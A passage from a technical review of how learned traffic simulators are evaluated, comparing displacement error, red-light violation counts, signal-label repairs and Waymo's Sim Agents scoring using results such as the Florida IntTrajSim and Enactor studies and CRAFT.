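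Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors where the network's output was uncertain, which reduces the influence of easy, uneventful driving. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, or 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks. The weighted error also correlated more strongly than the other offline errors with each of the study's more specific driving measures.

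Correlations of this size are easier to judge as a choice between two models. If error and driving quality both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of size r, the chance that the model with the lower error also drives better is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.39 gives 63%, 0.6 gives 70%, 0.69 gives 74% and 0.8 gives 80%. Choosing by FDE would therefore pick the worse driver in about three of ten random pairs from the 2025 study. That is better than tossing a coin, and perhaps good enough to discard hopeless candidates before an expensive simulation.

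The figures probably overstate how well displacement error predicts violations when the choice is between two good models. Some of the 82 variants were networks at early stages of training, and some had up to 30% of their units switched off. Such a wide range of quality makes a correlation larger. Developers usually choose between fully trained models with similar errors. At the second Florida site, for example, the ADEs of IntTrajSim and Enactor differed by six millimetres.

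## How far can violation counts be trusted, and which count is right?

Counting violations avoids the main weakness of displacement error, because an evaluator checks directly whether a car crossed on red. But the evaluator still has to choose thresholds, obtain correct signal states and decide how many violations to expect, and a poor choice can make the worse model look better.

### Thresholds and definitions

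When Ranjan and colleagues cut the time-to-collision threshold from four seconds to one, the near-miss count for their earlier improved model fell from 1,047 to 604. The threshold also affects which approach looks most dangerous.

| Approach | Encounters below 4 s | Encounters below 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound | 448 | 175 |
| Eastbound | 399 | 306 |
| Westbound | 200 | 123 |
| All | 1,047 | 604 |

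With a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold of four seconds, the northbound approach has the most encounters, but with a threshold of one second, the eastbound approach has far more than either of the others. Neither threshold is wrong, but the looser one includes some ordinary braking behind a queue, and the stricter one misses moderately close calls. Since the simulator supplies the TTC values, researchers could easily publish the counts at several thresholds.

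The group's definitions also changed between papers. In 2025, a pre-stopbar stoppage meant that a car with a clear road ahead covered its distance to the line at less than 0.5 metres per second of green. In the 2026 microsimulation paper, Ranjan and colleagues define it as a stop more than a vehicle length before the line on green. Read literally, the new definition leaves out the most obvious failure, a first car that stands one metre from the line through the whole green phase. It would also include every queued car still waiting for the car in front to move. SUMO's traffic must contain many of those, yet the paper reports no pre-stopbar stoppages for SUMO at the first intersection. The program probably applies a further condition that the written definition omits, so it is hard to say whether Enactor's count of 4 and the earlier model's 197 measure the same thing.

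Unsafe deceleration has a similar problem. The 2025 tables give it as a share of cars, while the 2026 paper defines it as a number of time steps. A car that brakes too hard for one second would count once in the first measure and ten times in the second.

A count of red-light violations treats a car that crosses a tenth of a second after the light changes the same as one that crosses 20 seconds later. In *Red light running*, a research summary for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Hu reports that many camera enforcement programmes allow a grace period of up to half a second. Violations later in the red phase are also more likely to cause crashes. The Florida papers don't give how long the light had been red for any of their violations. Those times would hardly change the verdict on IntTrajSim, where about half of all westbound cars ran the light, but they could matter a good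 deal for Enactor's five violations.

### Unmodified SUMO traffic also stops inside the intersection

Zero is the wrong target for some violation counts. Ranjan and colleagues expected no mid-intersection stoppages in their first study, but SUMO's own traffic has 44. All of them occur during westbound left turns, and they involve 35% of the cars making that turn.

| Mid-intersection stoppages | SUMO | Baseline model | Improved model | IntTrajSim |
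|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound left turns | 44 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All other movements | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

These cars were probably yielding lawfully to oncoming traffic. SUMO's 16 near misses for westbound left-turning cars and 16 for eastbound cars going straight look like the same 16 encounters, counted once for each car involved. Hu also notes that a driver who is still waiting to turn left when the light changes has not run it.

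However, eastbound cars turning left also face oncoming traffic, and none of the 102 stopped. A separate green arrow for that turn would explain the difference, but the papers don't describe the signal phases in enough detail to confirm it. One could settle this by checking whether an oncoming car passed in front of each of the 44 before it moved off.

If SUMO's 44 stoppages in the westbound left turn were vehicles yielding, the drop from 47 stoppages under the baseline to 1 under the improved model was only partly an improvement. The improved model removed 11 of the baseline's 12 stoppages that had no counterpart in SUMO's normal traffic. But it also removed all 35 of the baseline's stoppages in the westbound left turn, where the baseline had been fairly close to SUMO's count.

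IntTrajSim's single stoppage is not evidence of realism either, because it involved a northbound car turning left, a movement in which SUMO had no stoppages. Ranjan and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's mid-intersection result as comparable to SUMO's. The model's westbound left-turning cars had 36 encounters below one second, compared with 16 in SUMO, as one might expect if they turned without waiting for a gap.

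The 2026 paper handles this count better by using the neutral name "low-speed event" and printing SUMO's figures beside those of the models. At the first intersection, SUMO has 44 events, Enactor 16 and IntTrajSim 1. Enactor is closer to SUMO, although a reader who assumed that fewer is better would prefer IntTrajSim. At the second, Enactor has 82 events to SUMO's 41, so its cars stop too often there. But the paper gives only totals, and a model could match SUMO's total with cars stopping in the wrong places.

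### How much can one run show?

Enactor's 5 violations among 1,026 cars are a rate of 0.49%. A second run with different arrivals would probably give a slightly different number. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of cars and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

This gives a range from about 0.2% to 1.1%, if the cars are independent of one another.

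They aren't, since cars in the same queue affect one another. Statisticians often correct for such grouping by replacing n with a smaller effective sample size:

n(effective) = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Here m is the number of cars in a group. The correlation ρ is 0 if each car's behaviour is unrelated to that of the others in its group, and 1 if they all do the same thing. Ranjan and colleagues report that about seven cars were present at any moment, so seven is a reasonable guess for m. With ρ at 0.1, the 1,026 cars are equivalent to about 640 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.2% and 1.4%. With ρ at 0.5, they are equivalent to about 260, and the interval is 0.1% to 2.3%. Nobody has published the actual correlation, though anyone with the simulation logs could estimate it.

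The gap between Enactor and IntTrajSim remains clear after this correction. Even with ρ at 0.5, the lower limit for IntTrajSim's 169 violations is about 12%. Smaller differences could be due to chance. Enactor had five violations at the first intersection and one at the second. If the true rates were equal and each site had the same number of cars, six violations would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. Enactor's four stalls on green, compared with none for IntTrajSim, could also be chance.

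Even if no car in 1,026 ran the light, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent cars without a violation, or more than three hours of traffic at the Florida rate. All of these intervals account only for chance in the arrivals. A longer run can't show how much a retrained copy of the model would differ.

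### Missing and wrong signal labels

A simulator has the state of every traffic light, but in recorded traffic the states have to be inferred. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, examined more than 360,000 Waymo scenes with signals and found that 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown. The recording car's cameras mostly capture the lights facing its own approach, so the signals for cross traffic are often missing. The image-recognition software also makes mistakes.

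Liang describes a signal-labeling mistake at a large four-way intersection. The recording labels the southbound left-turn signal red for the first two seconds, while cars are making that turn. An evaluator who trusted the label would count lawful drivers as violators, and a model trained on the scene would learn that cars sometimes go on red.

Yan and colleagues correct the labels by inferring the light's state from how cars move. For each movement through the intersection, they average the speed and acceleration of the cars near the line over a second before and after each moment. Cars moving faster than 3.5 metres per second or speeding up suggest a green light, while cars that are almost stationary or braking hard suggest a red one. When this evidence is strong enough, they override the recorded state.

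Signals never give green at the same time to conflicting movements that need separate phases, so the method then picks the best-fitting combination of green lights from those permitted. A standard four-way intersection has ten such combinations. The method also smooths out phases that are too short to be real and adds a yellow phase after each green. In a test, Yan and colleagues simulated an intersection in Ann Arbor, hid most of the signal states and corrupted some of the rest. The method recovered 96% to 98% of the true states.

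Repairing the traffic-light labels in the Waymo data reduced the share of scenes with at least one apparent red-light violation from 15.7% to 2.9%, so most of the apparent violations were probably label errors. The 2.9% figure is still an imperfect measure of human driving, because the repair method assumes that most drivers obey the light. If a single car runs a red light at speed and no cross traffic is moving, the method is likely to relabel the light as green and miss the violation. The remaining label errors have the opposite effect, adding false violations to the count. These problems affect any red-light score based on Waymo's recordings, including the one now used in Waymo's own simulation challenge.

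The Florida camera data have the same circularity. Ranjan and colleagues inferred the signal phases for their hour of real traffic from when the vehicles moved, so a count of human violations in that hour would partly depend on the same movements used to infer the signals.

*DriveZero* (2026), which describes a learned driving system, counts a violation only in scenes where the recorded human driver complied. This avoids some false violations, because a scene is excluded if a wrong label makes the human appear to run the light. One version of the system still had a violation rate of 3.88% under this rule. The filter needs a recorded driver for comparison, so it can't help with new traffic or a signal plan that nobody has used.

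### Right turns and cars over the line

A fair count of right-turn violations at red lights must consider whether the intersection allows the turn and whether the car stopped first. Hu writes that even where the law permits right turns on red, a driver who fails to stop completely before turning may still count as a red-light runner. Leaving out all right turns is simpler but misses real violations. For the Florida models, leaving them out makes little difference to the conclusion. IntTrajSim still has 100 violations among 706 cars, or 14%, and the earlier improved model has 83, or 12%.

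Liang notes that real drivers waiting at a red light sometimes edge slightly past the stop line, which SUMO's drivers don't do. SUMO would have accelerated such a car into the intersection, so the conversion program had to hold it in place, except in the rightmost lane, where cars can often turn on red.

If violations are counted only by whether a car crosses the stop line, a car that stops half a metre too far forward adds one violation, as does a car that drives through at full speed. The first may block a crosswalk, while the second may hit someone crossing the intersection. Recording how far each car went past the line, and whether it kept going, would separate the two. This would be especially useful for the version of Enactor without the bumper input, which tended to overshoot the line.

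### How often do real drivers run red lights?

Hu cites two American studies that counted violations at intersections without enforcement cameras. In the first, a driver ran a red light about every 20 minutes at each of five busy intersections in Fairfax, Virginia. In the second, which covered 19 intersections in four states, the average was 3.2 violations an hour. Converting the Florida counts to hourly rates allows a rough comparison with these figures.

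| Traffic | Red-light violations per hour |
|---|---|
| Real drivers, Fairfax | 3 |
| Real drivers, four states | 3.2 |
| Enactor, first intersection | 4.5 |
| Enactor, second intersection | 0.9 |
| IntTrajSim, first intersection | 152 |
| IntTrajSim, second intersection | 250 |

At its better site, IntTrajSim's cars run red lights about 50 times as often as the real drivers. Enactor's rates are similar to human rates, but only by coincidence, because it trained on traffic that obeyed the law. The human figures are also more than 20 years old. Busy intersections probably had more traffic than the Florida simulation's roughly 920 cars an hour, so the human rate per car may be well below Enactor's at the first site.

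With the repaired Waymo labels, 2.9% of nine-second scenes contain violations. An hour contains 400 such scenes, so this would mean at least 11 or 12 violations an hour, compared with about 63 with the original labels. The repaired figure is nearly four times the rate in the two American studies. Waymo's scenes may come from busier places, but remaining label errors and lawful right turns on red, which the definition counts as violations, could also account for some of the difference.

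Red-light running appears to be far more common at some intersections. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses drone recordings of six signalised intersections in four Chinese cities, with synchronised signal data. It reports red-light running rates of 18% and 14% for motor vehicles at two sites in Chongqing. If these figures are right, IntTrajSim's 16.5% would not be unusual there. However, a program produced the labels from maps, signal states and trajectories, and Li and colleagues warn that errors in any of these inputs carry over into the labels. They have not yet checked the labels against a large sample of human judgements.

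There is no single human violation rate to aim for, even at one intersection. Hu describes a Philadelphia study in which lengthening the yellow light by about a second reduced violations by 36%. Adding cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96%. Together, these changes would leave fewer than 3 of every 100 original violations. In a Texas study, *Development of Guidelines for Identifying and Treating Locations with a Red-Light-Running Problem*, Bonneson and Zimmerman (2004) modelled violations as depending on the length of the yellow, traffic speed, cycle length, the share of heavy vehicles and other factors. They considered only drivers going straight through, so their rates would not apply directly to a count that includes turns.

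### Zero violations or human rates?

The right violation count depends partly on the training data. In the Florida experiments, the simulated SUMO drivers never ran a red light, so any red-light violation in the predictions is a modelling error. Zero is also the right target for software that drives an automated vehicle, because the developer wants the car to obey the light whatever human drivers do.

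Zero violations is also a reasonable target when a road authority compares signal plans by how long cars wait, because three violations an hour would barely affect the average delay. But if half the simulated cars on one approach ignore the light, the measured delay will be much too short, and the authority could choose the wrong plan.

But a simulator in which nobody runs a red light is useless for some safety questions. It would predict no violations whether the yellow was short or long, so it could not have predicted the 36% reduction in Philadelphia. Developers testing an automated vehicle also need the simulated cars around it to break the rules sometimes. Li and colleagues argue that such a vehicle can't assume that surrounding road users will comply. Ranjan and colleagues similarly criticise traditional simulators for being unable to represent a drunk or distracted driver who misses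 a signal.

For these uses, a simulator's violations need to match human ones in circumstances as well as in number. Yan and colleagues note that crossings shortly after the light turns red are more common than those well into the red phase. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found the opposite among driving systems in the CARLA simulator, where most violations occurred when the light had been red for a while. A simulator could therefore have the right number of violations per hour and still produce far too many of these late crossings, which are more dangerous.

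Another check is whether simulated cars stop for a changing light when human drivers would. Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel (2026), in *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer*, recorded 449 approaches by human drivers to a changing light. The best single predictor of whether a driver stopped was the deceleration needed to do so. Ignoring reaction time, this is v²/2d for a car at speed v and distance d from the line. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h), a car 60 metres away needs to brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, while one 25 metres away needs 3.9. In a realistic model, cars should stop much more often at 60 metres than at 25, and their decisions should vary between runs when the choice is close. In one of Liang's SUMO examples, the same car stops for the yellow in one run and drives through on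 yellow in two others, and all three runs are lawful.

Verifying that a simulator matches the human violation rate takes many hours of simulated traffic, because real violations are rare. To estimate a rate of three an hour to within about 20%, a researcher needs roughly 100 violations, or 33 hours of traffic, and more if violations come in groups. For testing automated vehicles, it may be more practical to keep the background traffic lawful and add violations deliberately, at a known rate and a chosen number of seconds after the light turns red. SUMO's rule-based drivers already have settings for this. This method doesn't work for studying yellow-light durations, because there the number of violations is the result to be predicted.

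## Do other common scores reveal the violations?

Few evaluations of learned traffic models count red-light violations. More often, researchers supplement displacement error with likelihoods, miss rates, joint errors, tests of whether a trajectory is admissible, comparisons of traffic flow, or the composite score of Waymo's simulation challenge. Of these, only the Waymo score accounts for traffic signals, with a weight of 5%.

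### Likelihood

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) heavily penalises a model that puts nearly all its probability on a car driving through a red light when the real car stopped. The penalty is much smaller if the model splits its probability evenly between stopping and driving on. If the two futures are far apart, the density at the true position is half what it would be with all the probability on stopping, so the NLL is higher by log 2, or 0.69. Halving both the spread and the errors of the predicted positions lowers the NLL by 1.39, as in the earlier calculation. A precise model that runs the light half the time can therefore score better than a less precise one that always stops, even in the windows where the light matters.

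The NLL formula also doesn't include the stop line's position. In the earlier braking example, the cars braking at 2.3 and 2.7 metres per second squared are equally far from the true car at every step of a two-second prediction. Predictions with bell curves of equal width centred on these two cars therefore have the same NLL, though only the first car later runs the light.

For IntTrajSim, Ranjan and colleagues report a lower, and therefore better, NLL at the second Florida intersection than at the first (−4.30 against −3.7), but more red-light violations (278 against 169). Enactor's NLLs are lower still, at −7.12 and −7.17, but the researchers warn against comparing NLL across the two models. A probability density depends on the units of the predicted quantity, and IntTrajSim predicts positions while Enactor predicts speed and heading. An error of 1 metre per second in speed moves a car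 only 0.1 metres in a tenth of a second. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the same one-step forecast therefore has ten times the density when expressed as a position, which lowers its NLL by 2.3.

### Miss rate and its lane-based version

A miss rate replaces the average distance with a yes-or-no test, which seems better suited to detecting stop-line violations. *LMR* (Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common version, in which a prediction misses if its endpoint is more than two metres from the recorded one. If the model makes several predictions, the result counts as a miss only if all of them miss.

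The Lane Miss Rate (LMR) is a version of the miss rate that measures distance along the lanes. It assigns the predicted and true endpoints to lane centre lines and counts a miss if no route along the lanes connects them, or if the route is longer than 0.7 metres plus 0.2 seconds times the recorded car's average speed. A prediction that ends just inside the oncoming lane is therefore a miss, even if it is within two metres of the true endpoint.

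Neither version separates lawful from unlawful stops in the braking example. The true car stops half a metre before the line and averages 4 metres per second over five seconds, so the LMR threshold is 1.5 metres.

| Predicted braking (m/s²) | Where the car stops | Distance from true endpoint | Miss rate | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.24 m past the line | 1.74 m | Hit | Miss |
| 2.4 | 0.33 m past the line | 0.83 m | Hit | Hit |
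| 2.7 | 1.98 m before the line | 1.48 m | Hit | Hit |
| 3.0 | 3.83 m before the line | 3.33 m | Miss | Miss |

Both measures count the car that stops 33 centimetres past the line as a hit and the lawful car that brakes hardest as a miss. The tolerance extends in both directions from the recorded endpoint, and LMR follows the lane across the stop line and into the intersection without treating the line as a boundary.

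A prediction in which the car never brakes would end 30 metres from the true endpoint after five seconds, so both measures would count it as a miss, but ordinary misses are so common that it would hardly stand out. Schmidt and colleagues tested three predictors on six-second forecasts. The best one missed 71% of the time by the usual measure and 69% by LMR when judged on its most probable prediction. With six predictions per car, the figures were 26% and 30%. LMR also ranked the three models in the same order as minADE and minFDE, so it would not have changed the choice of model in that test.

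### Joint scores

When a scene contains several cars, minADE usually takes the best sample for each car separately. Suppose one car yields to another, and a model produces two samples, one in which both cars go and one in which both wait. Each car's true path appears in one of the samples, so both cars have a minADE of zero, although neither sample shows one car yielding to the other. In *Joint Metrics Matter*, Weng and colleagues (2023) argued for joint scores, which average the error over all cars within each sample before taking the minimum, so a single sample has to fit the whole scene.

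Best-of-six scoring is less lenient towards red-light running when the same sample must be used for every car. Suppose a model predicts that a car will run a red light in half of its samples. There is a 98% chance that at least one of six samples shows that car stopping. If three cars face a red light and the predictions for each are independent, the chance that at least one of the six shows all three stopping is only 55%.

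A joint score is still a displacement error, however, so it can also be low when a predicted car wrongly crosses the stop line. It is most useful for detecting trajectories that are incompatible with each other, and a car running a red light on an empty road doesn't conflict with any other car's trajectory.

### Admissibility tests

Chen and colleagues count a trajectory as admissible if it stays on the road, ends pointing within 90 degrees of the lane's direction, and has an acceleration between −2 and 1.47 metres per second squared. None of these three tests covers traffic signals.

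A car that drives through a red light at a steady 10 metres per second passes all three tests. The real driver in the braking example, who brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop lawfully, fails the acceleration test, as do all four predicted cars in the table above. Chen and colleagues chose the limits to represent normal driving, and gentler stops would pass. But at an intersection with traffic lights, a model whose predicted cars run a red light could score better on this test than one whose cars brake firmly for it.

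### Speed and travel-time distributions

Traffic engineers often judge a simulator by whether it reproduces aggregate flow, such as the distribution of speeds or travel times. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result. If both are bell curves, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula becomes

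KL = log(σ₂/σ₁) + ( σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)² ) / 2σ₂² − 1/2

Ranjan and colleagues compared their models with SUMO in this way. At the first intersection, SUMO's speeds had a mean of 2.82 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3.77. The version of Enactor without the leading car's bumper position had a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 3.59. These values give 0.0489 + 0.4535 − 0.5 = 0.0024.

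| | Mean speed | Speed KL | Mean travel time | Travel-time KL | Red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 2.82 m/s | – | 28.2 s | – | 0 |
| Enactor without bumper position | 2.87 m/s | 0.0024 | 27.2 s | 0.0019 | 199 |
| Enactor | 2.68 m/s | 0.0063 | 28.8 s | 0.0009 | 5 |
| IntTrajSim with post-processing | 3.28 m/s | 0.0112 | 23.9 s | 0.0404 | 169 |
| IntTrajSim without post-processing | 4.81 m/s | 0.1318 | 16.3 s | 0.2885 | 175 |

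The model with the best speed score has the most red-light violations. IntTrajSim's post-processing was meant to make cars stop at the line. It removed only 6 of 175 violations but improved the speed score about twelvefold and the travel-time score sevenfold, so anyone looking only at these flow scores would have judged it a success.

One reason for the mismatch is that these distributions pool all cars, directions and moments. IntTrajSim's violations were almost all westbound, so orderly traffic on the other approaches dilutes their effect. The score also reduces each distribution to a bell curve defined only by its mean and spread, and very different traffic can share both. A curve with a mean of 2.82 and a standard deviation of 3.77 puts 23% of its probability on negative speeds, because the real distribution consists largely of standing cars and cars moving at normal speed.

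Travel time is more informative. Enactor does best on it, and IntTrajSim's unprocessed cars took 16 seconds to get through instead of 28, a clear sign that something was wrong. Yet the version of Enactor with 199 violations came second. If each of those 199 cars had avoided a 20-second wait, the mean travel time over all 1,026 cars would have been almost four seconds shorter than SUMO's, but it was only one second shorter. Many of the cars probably overshot the line and then waited beyond it, and delays from the 37 cars that stalled on green would have offset some of the time others saved.

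Ranjan and colleagues treat realistic flow and realistic safety as separate objectives. Their figures support their argument that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

### How the Waymo challenge scores a simulator

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge provides the best-known common score for learned traffic simulators. According to Waymo's official page, *Sim Agents*, entrants receive one second of recorded motion and a map, and submit 32 eight-second rollouts, each covering all the road users present at the start. The rollouts should differ because real traffic could have continued in several ways.

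The score measures how probable the recorded behaviour looks among the 32 simulated futures. Whole trajectories are too complex to compare in this way, so the evaluation divides behaviour into separate features. Fauth (2025), in *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, a master's thesis, explains the calculation. For the speed of one car, the program collects its simulated speeds at all 80 time steps of all 32 rollouts, 2,560 values in total, and sorts them into ten bins, each 2.5 metres per second wide. It then looks up what share of the values fell into the same bin as the recorded speed at each time step. If p(t) is that share at step t, the car's score for speed is

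m = exp( (1/T) × ( log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(T) ) )

The realism meta-metric is the weighted sum of the scores for all features. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights for the 2025 edition.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collision (yes or no) | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road (yes or no) | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
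| Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Running a red light (yes or no) | 0.05 |

No feature covers standing still on green. A stalled car would lose points mainly through its speed, which has a weight of only 0.05.

Pooling the time steps also removes the order of events. Suppose a real car waits at a red light for four seconds and then drives off. A simulated car that drove through the red light first and then stood still for four seconds could have the same distribution of speeds. Montali and colleagues pooled the steps deliberately, so that a simulator would not have to reproduce each action at exactly the recorded moment. As a side effect, a perfect score is impossible, and submitting the recording itself 32 times scored only 0.722 in the 2023 edition.

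Waymo reports minADE but doesn't use it to rank entries. In the 2023 results, entries with a lower minADE tended to have a higher composite score, although the two rankings differed. Montali and colleagues found no such trend for plain ADE. The winning entry, MVTE, had a higher ADE (3.86 metres) than the lower-ranked MTR+++ (2.13 metres).

The 2023 edition had nine features, none of them about traffic signals, and the 2024 edition had no red-light feature either. Liang reports that SUMO's rule-following drivers scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition. All six learned systems in the comparison scored higher, including TrafficBots, which scored 0.699 even though it collided often in Liang's 60-second runs.

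### What running a red light costs

Waymo added the red-light feature in 2025. It applies only to vehicles, and each vehicle gets a single yes or no per rollout, with "yes" if it crosses on red at any of the 80 steps. When the recorded driver obeyed the light, the vehicle's score is essentially the share of the 32 rollouts in which the simulated vehicle also obeyed it. If the simulated vehicle ran the light in 2 of the 32, it would score 30/32, or 0.94.

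Suppose a model's cars run red lights in 4% of cases, spread evenly over cars whose recorded drivers all obeyed. The average score for this feature falls from 1 to 0.96. With a weight of 0.05, the realism meta-metric falls by

0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

The other features would add a little to this loss. If 4% of a waiting car's simulated speeds come from rollouts in which it drove on, the likelihood of its recorded speeds falls by at most about 4%, which removes less than 0.001 of the total. Distances to other road users would also change, and a resulting collision would lower the score more.

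The eight published methods that Pei and colleagues compare score between 0.7814 and 0.7858. A loss of 0.002 would move their own model, SMART-R1, from first place to fourth. So the penalty matters in a close competition, but a small improvement elsewhere can cancel it. SMART-R1's average score on the four motion features is 0.009 higher than that of SMART, the model it builds on. These features have a combined weight of 0.20, so the improvement adds 0.0018, nearly enough to offset the penalty for running red lights in 4% of cases.

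Red-light violations can lower the total score by at most 0.05, even if a model commits one in every rollout. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse ran the equivalent test for collisions by starting with perfect copies of the recordings and adding one collision to every rollout. The total fell by 0.25, from 0.82 to 0.57, which is the full weight of the collision feature.

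The 4% is also a share of all scored vehicles, many of which never face a red light in their eight seconds. If only one in ten did, a 4% violation rate would mean that 40% of the vehicles facing a red light ran it, and the loss would still be 0.002.

The estimate is less certain if the violations are concentrated in a few cars. Fauth's formulas average the scores over cars, so the result is the same whether every car runs the light in 4% of its rollouts or 4% of the cars run it every time. But Fauth's worked example averages the logarithms over cars first, which penalises a car that always violates much more heavily. If each scene has eight scored cars and at most one always runs the light, the loss would be about 0.008 instead of 0.002, using the small correction for empty bins that Montali and colleagues describe.

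The order of averaging also determines whether the score rewards a simulator for imitating human violations. Suppose real drivers run the light in 3% of cases, and nobody can predict which. If the program averages the scores directly, a model that never runs a light gets 0.97 on this feature, while a model that matches the human rate gets only 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.94. If the program averages the logarithms of the scores instead, the model that matches the human rate scores higher.

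### Errors in the recordings

The feature compares simulated cars with recorded ones, so it also penalises lawful driving wherever the recording shows a violation. Cornelisse demonstrated this for collisions and leaving the road. In 5,000 Waymo scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision, which Cornelisse attributes almost entirely to labelling errors, and 16.3% left the road. A hypothetical driver that copied every recording, except that it never collided or left the road, scored 0.72, far below the score for an exact copy with the errors included.

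The same thing can happen at traffic lights, because Yan and colleagues found errors in Waymo's signal labels. If a wrong label makes a real driver appear to run a light, a simulated car that stops gets a score near zero for this feature.

Entrants are at a further disadvantage because, as Liang notes, they receive only the first second of signal states. If the evaluation uses the recorded signal for all eight seconds, a simulated car may run a light that turned red after that first second. Such a crossing shows that the model predicted the signal incorrectly, not that it would run a red light included in its input.

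The estimate of 0.002 applies to the 2025 scoring, because in August 2026 Waymo's page still described the 2025 metrics and linked to the 2025 rules.

The red-light score is more informative on its own than within the total. Pei and colleagues report it separately for three versions of their model, including one trained with the realism meta-metric as a reward. The scores are 0.9809, 0.9805 and 0.9817. They differ by only about 0.001, so a drop of 0.04 would be obvious. The scores don't translate directly into violation rates, because part of the 2% shortfall may come from real violations in the recordings, wrong labels and signal changes that the model could not see.

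## Do rule-based scores stay informative once models are trained on them?

A model whose cars never move commits no red-light violations, but it would fail a count of cars stalling on green. The two counts therefore need to be read together, though poor traffic can still pass both. If a model's cars crept forward at 0.6 metres per second, just above the 2025 Florida study's threshold for stalling, a car 14 metres from the line would take 23 seconds to reach it without counting as stalled. A driver accelerating at 2 metres per second squared would take less than four. Travel times would reveal the problem. In their 2026 paper, Ranjan and colleagues say that flow, rule compliance and close-range interaction should be read together. Enactor, with few red-light violations but many near misses, shows why.

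Training can push a model towards keeping cars stationary if it penalises violations and rewards nothing else. Even Waymo's realism meta-metric penalises stationary cars fairly lightly. Colliding, leaving the road and running red lights carry 0.55 of its total weight, and a stationary car rarely does any of these.

One solution is to reward progress as well. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a network to drive every car in a scene, using only rewards. A car gained 1 point for reaching the recorded driver's final position and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. In 10,000 held-out Waymo scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. But the researchers left out traffic lights, so the cars had no reason to stop at red ones. They also say it is unclear how closely the cars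 resemble human drivers.

### How CRAFT steers a simulator

Wang and colleagues built CRAFT to correct the unexplained stops and other faults that they attribute to causes missing from the recordings. CRAFT influences which moves the original simulator makes without changing the simulator itself.

First, a program checks every vehicle at every step of the 32 CAT-K rollouts of each recorded scene against six rules. It labels a step abnormal if the vehicle collides, leaves the road, drives the wrong way, jitters back and forth, stops for no visible reason, or breaks the signal rule by running a red light or standing still on green. Collisions make up 38% of the abnormal steps in the training data, and signal violations make up 15%.

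Next, Wang and colleagues train a second network, the evaluator, to predict these labels. They also use comparisons to train it to score a vehicle's normal driving above its later failure in the same rollout, and to score a rollout in which the vehicle behaves normally above one of the same scene in which it doesn't.

During a new simulation, CAT-K proposes 32 candidate moves for each vehicle, each half a second long. CRAFT works out the scene that would follow, and the evaluator gives the vehicle a score R between 0 and 1. CRAFT then adjusts the probability of each move:

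new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × R)

Wang and colleagues set β to 2. Suppose a car approaching a red light has only two candidates: driving on, with a probability of 0.8 and a score of 0.1, and braking, with a probability of 0.2 and a score of 0.9. The weights become 0.8 × e^0.2 = 0.98 and 0.2 × e^1.8 = 1.21, so the probability of braking rises from 20% to 55%. If the simulator had given braking a probability of 1%, even a perfect score could not raise it above about 7%. A move outside the 32 candidates can't be chosen. In one failure the paper describes, a car stops needlessly at a T-junction because none of its candidates would have kept it moving properly.

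Wang and colleagues report 31.2% fewer collisions and 33.2% fewer traffic violations, but the two figures come from different simulators. With CAT-K, the share of scenes containing a collision fell by 31.2% (from 15.7% to 10.8%), and the share with a signal violation fell by 27% (from 36.5% to 26.6%). With SMART, signal violations fell by 33.2% (from 38.8% to 25.9%), but collisions fell by only 21%. The improvement is substantial in both simulators.

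### Would displacement error have shown the gain?

The paper also scores each method by Waymo's procedure, which counts only red-light running as a traffic violation.

| Method | ADE | minADE | Realism | Collisions | Red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 4.00 m | 1.96 m | 0.763 | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 3.44 m | 3.14 m | 0.719 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| CAT-K | 3.88 m | 1.99 m | 0.765 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
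| CAT-K with the six rules applied directly | 3.89 m | 2.37 m | 0.761 | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 3.55 m | 3.34 m | 0.719 | 3.9% | 2.3% |

CRAFT improves ADE by 9% with CAT-K and 14% with SMART, but worsens minADE by 60% or more. Someone choosing a model by ADE would therefore have favoured CRAFT, while someone using minADE or the realism score would have rejected it.

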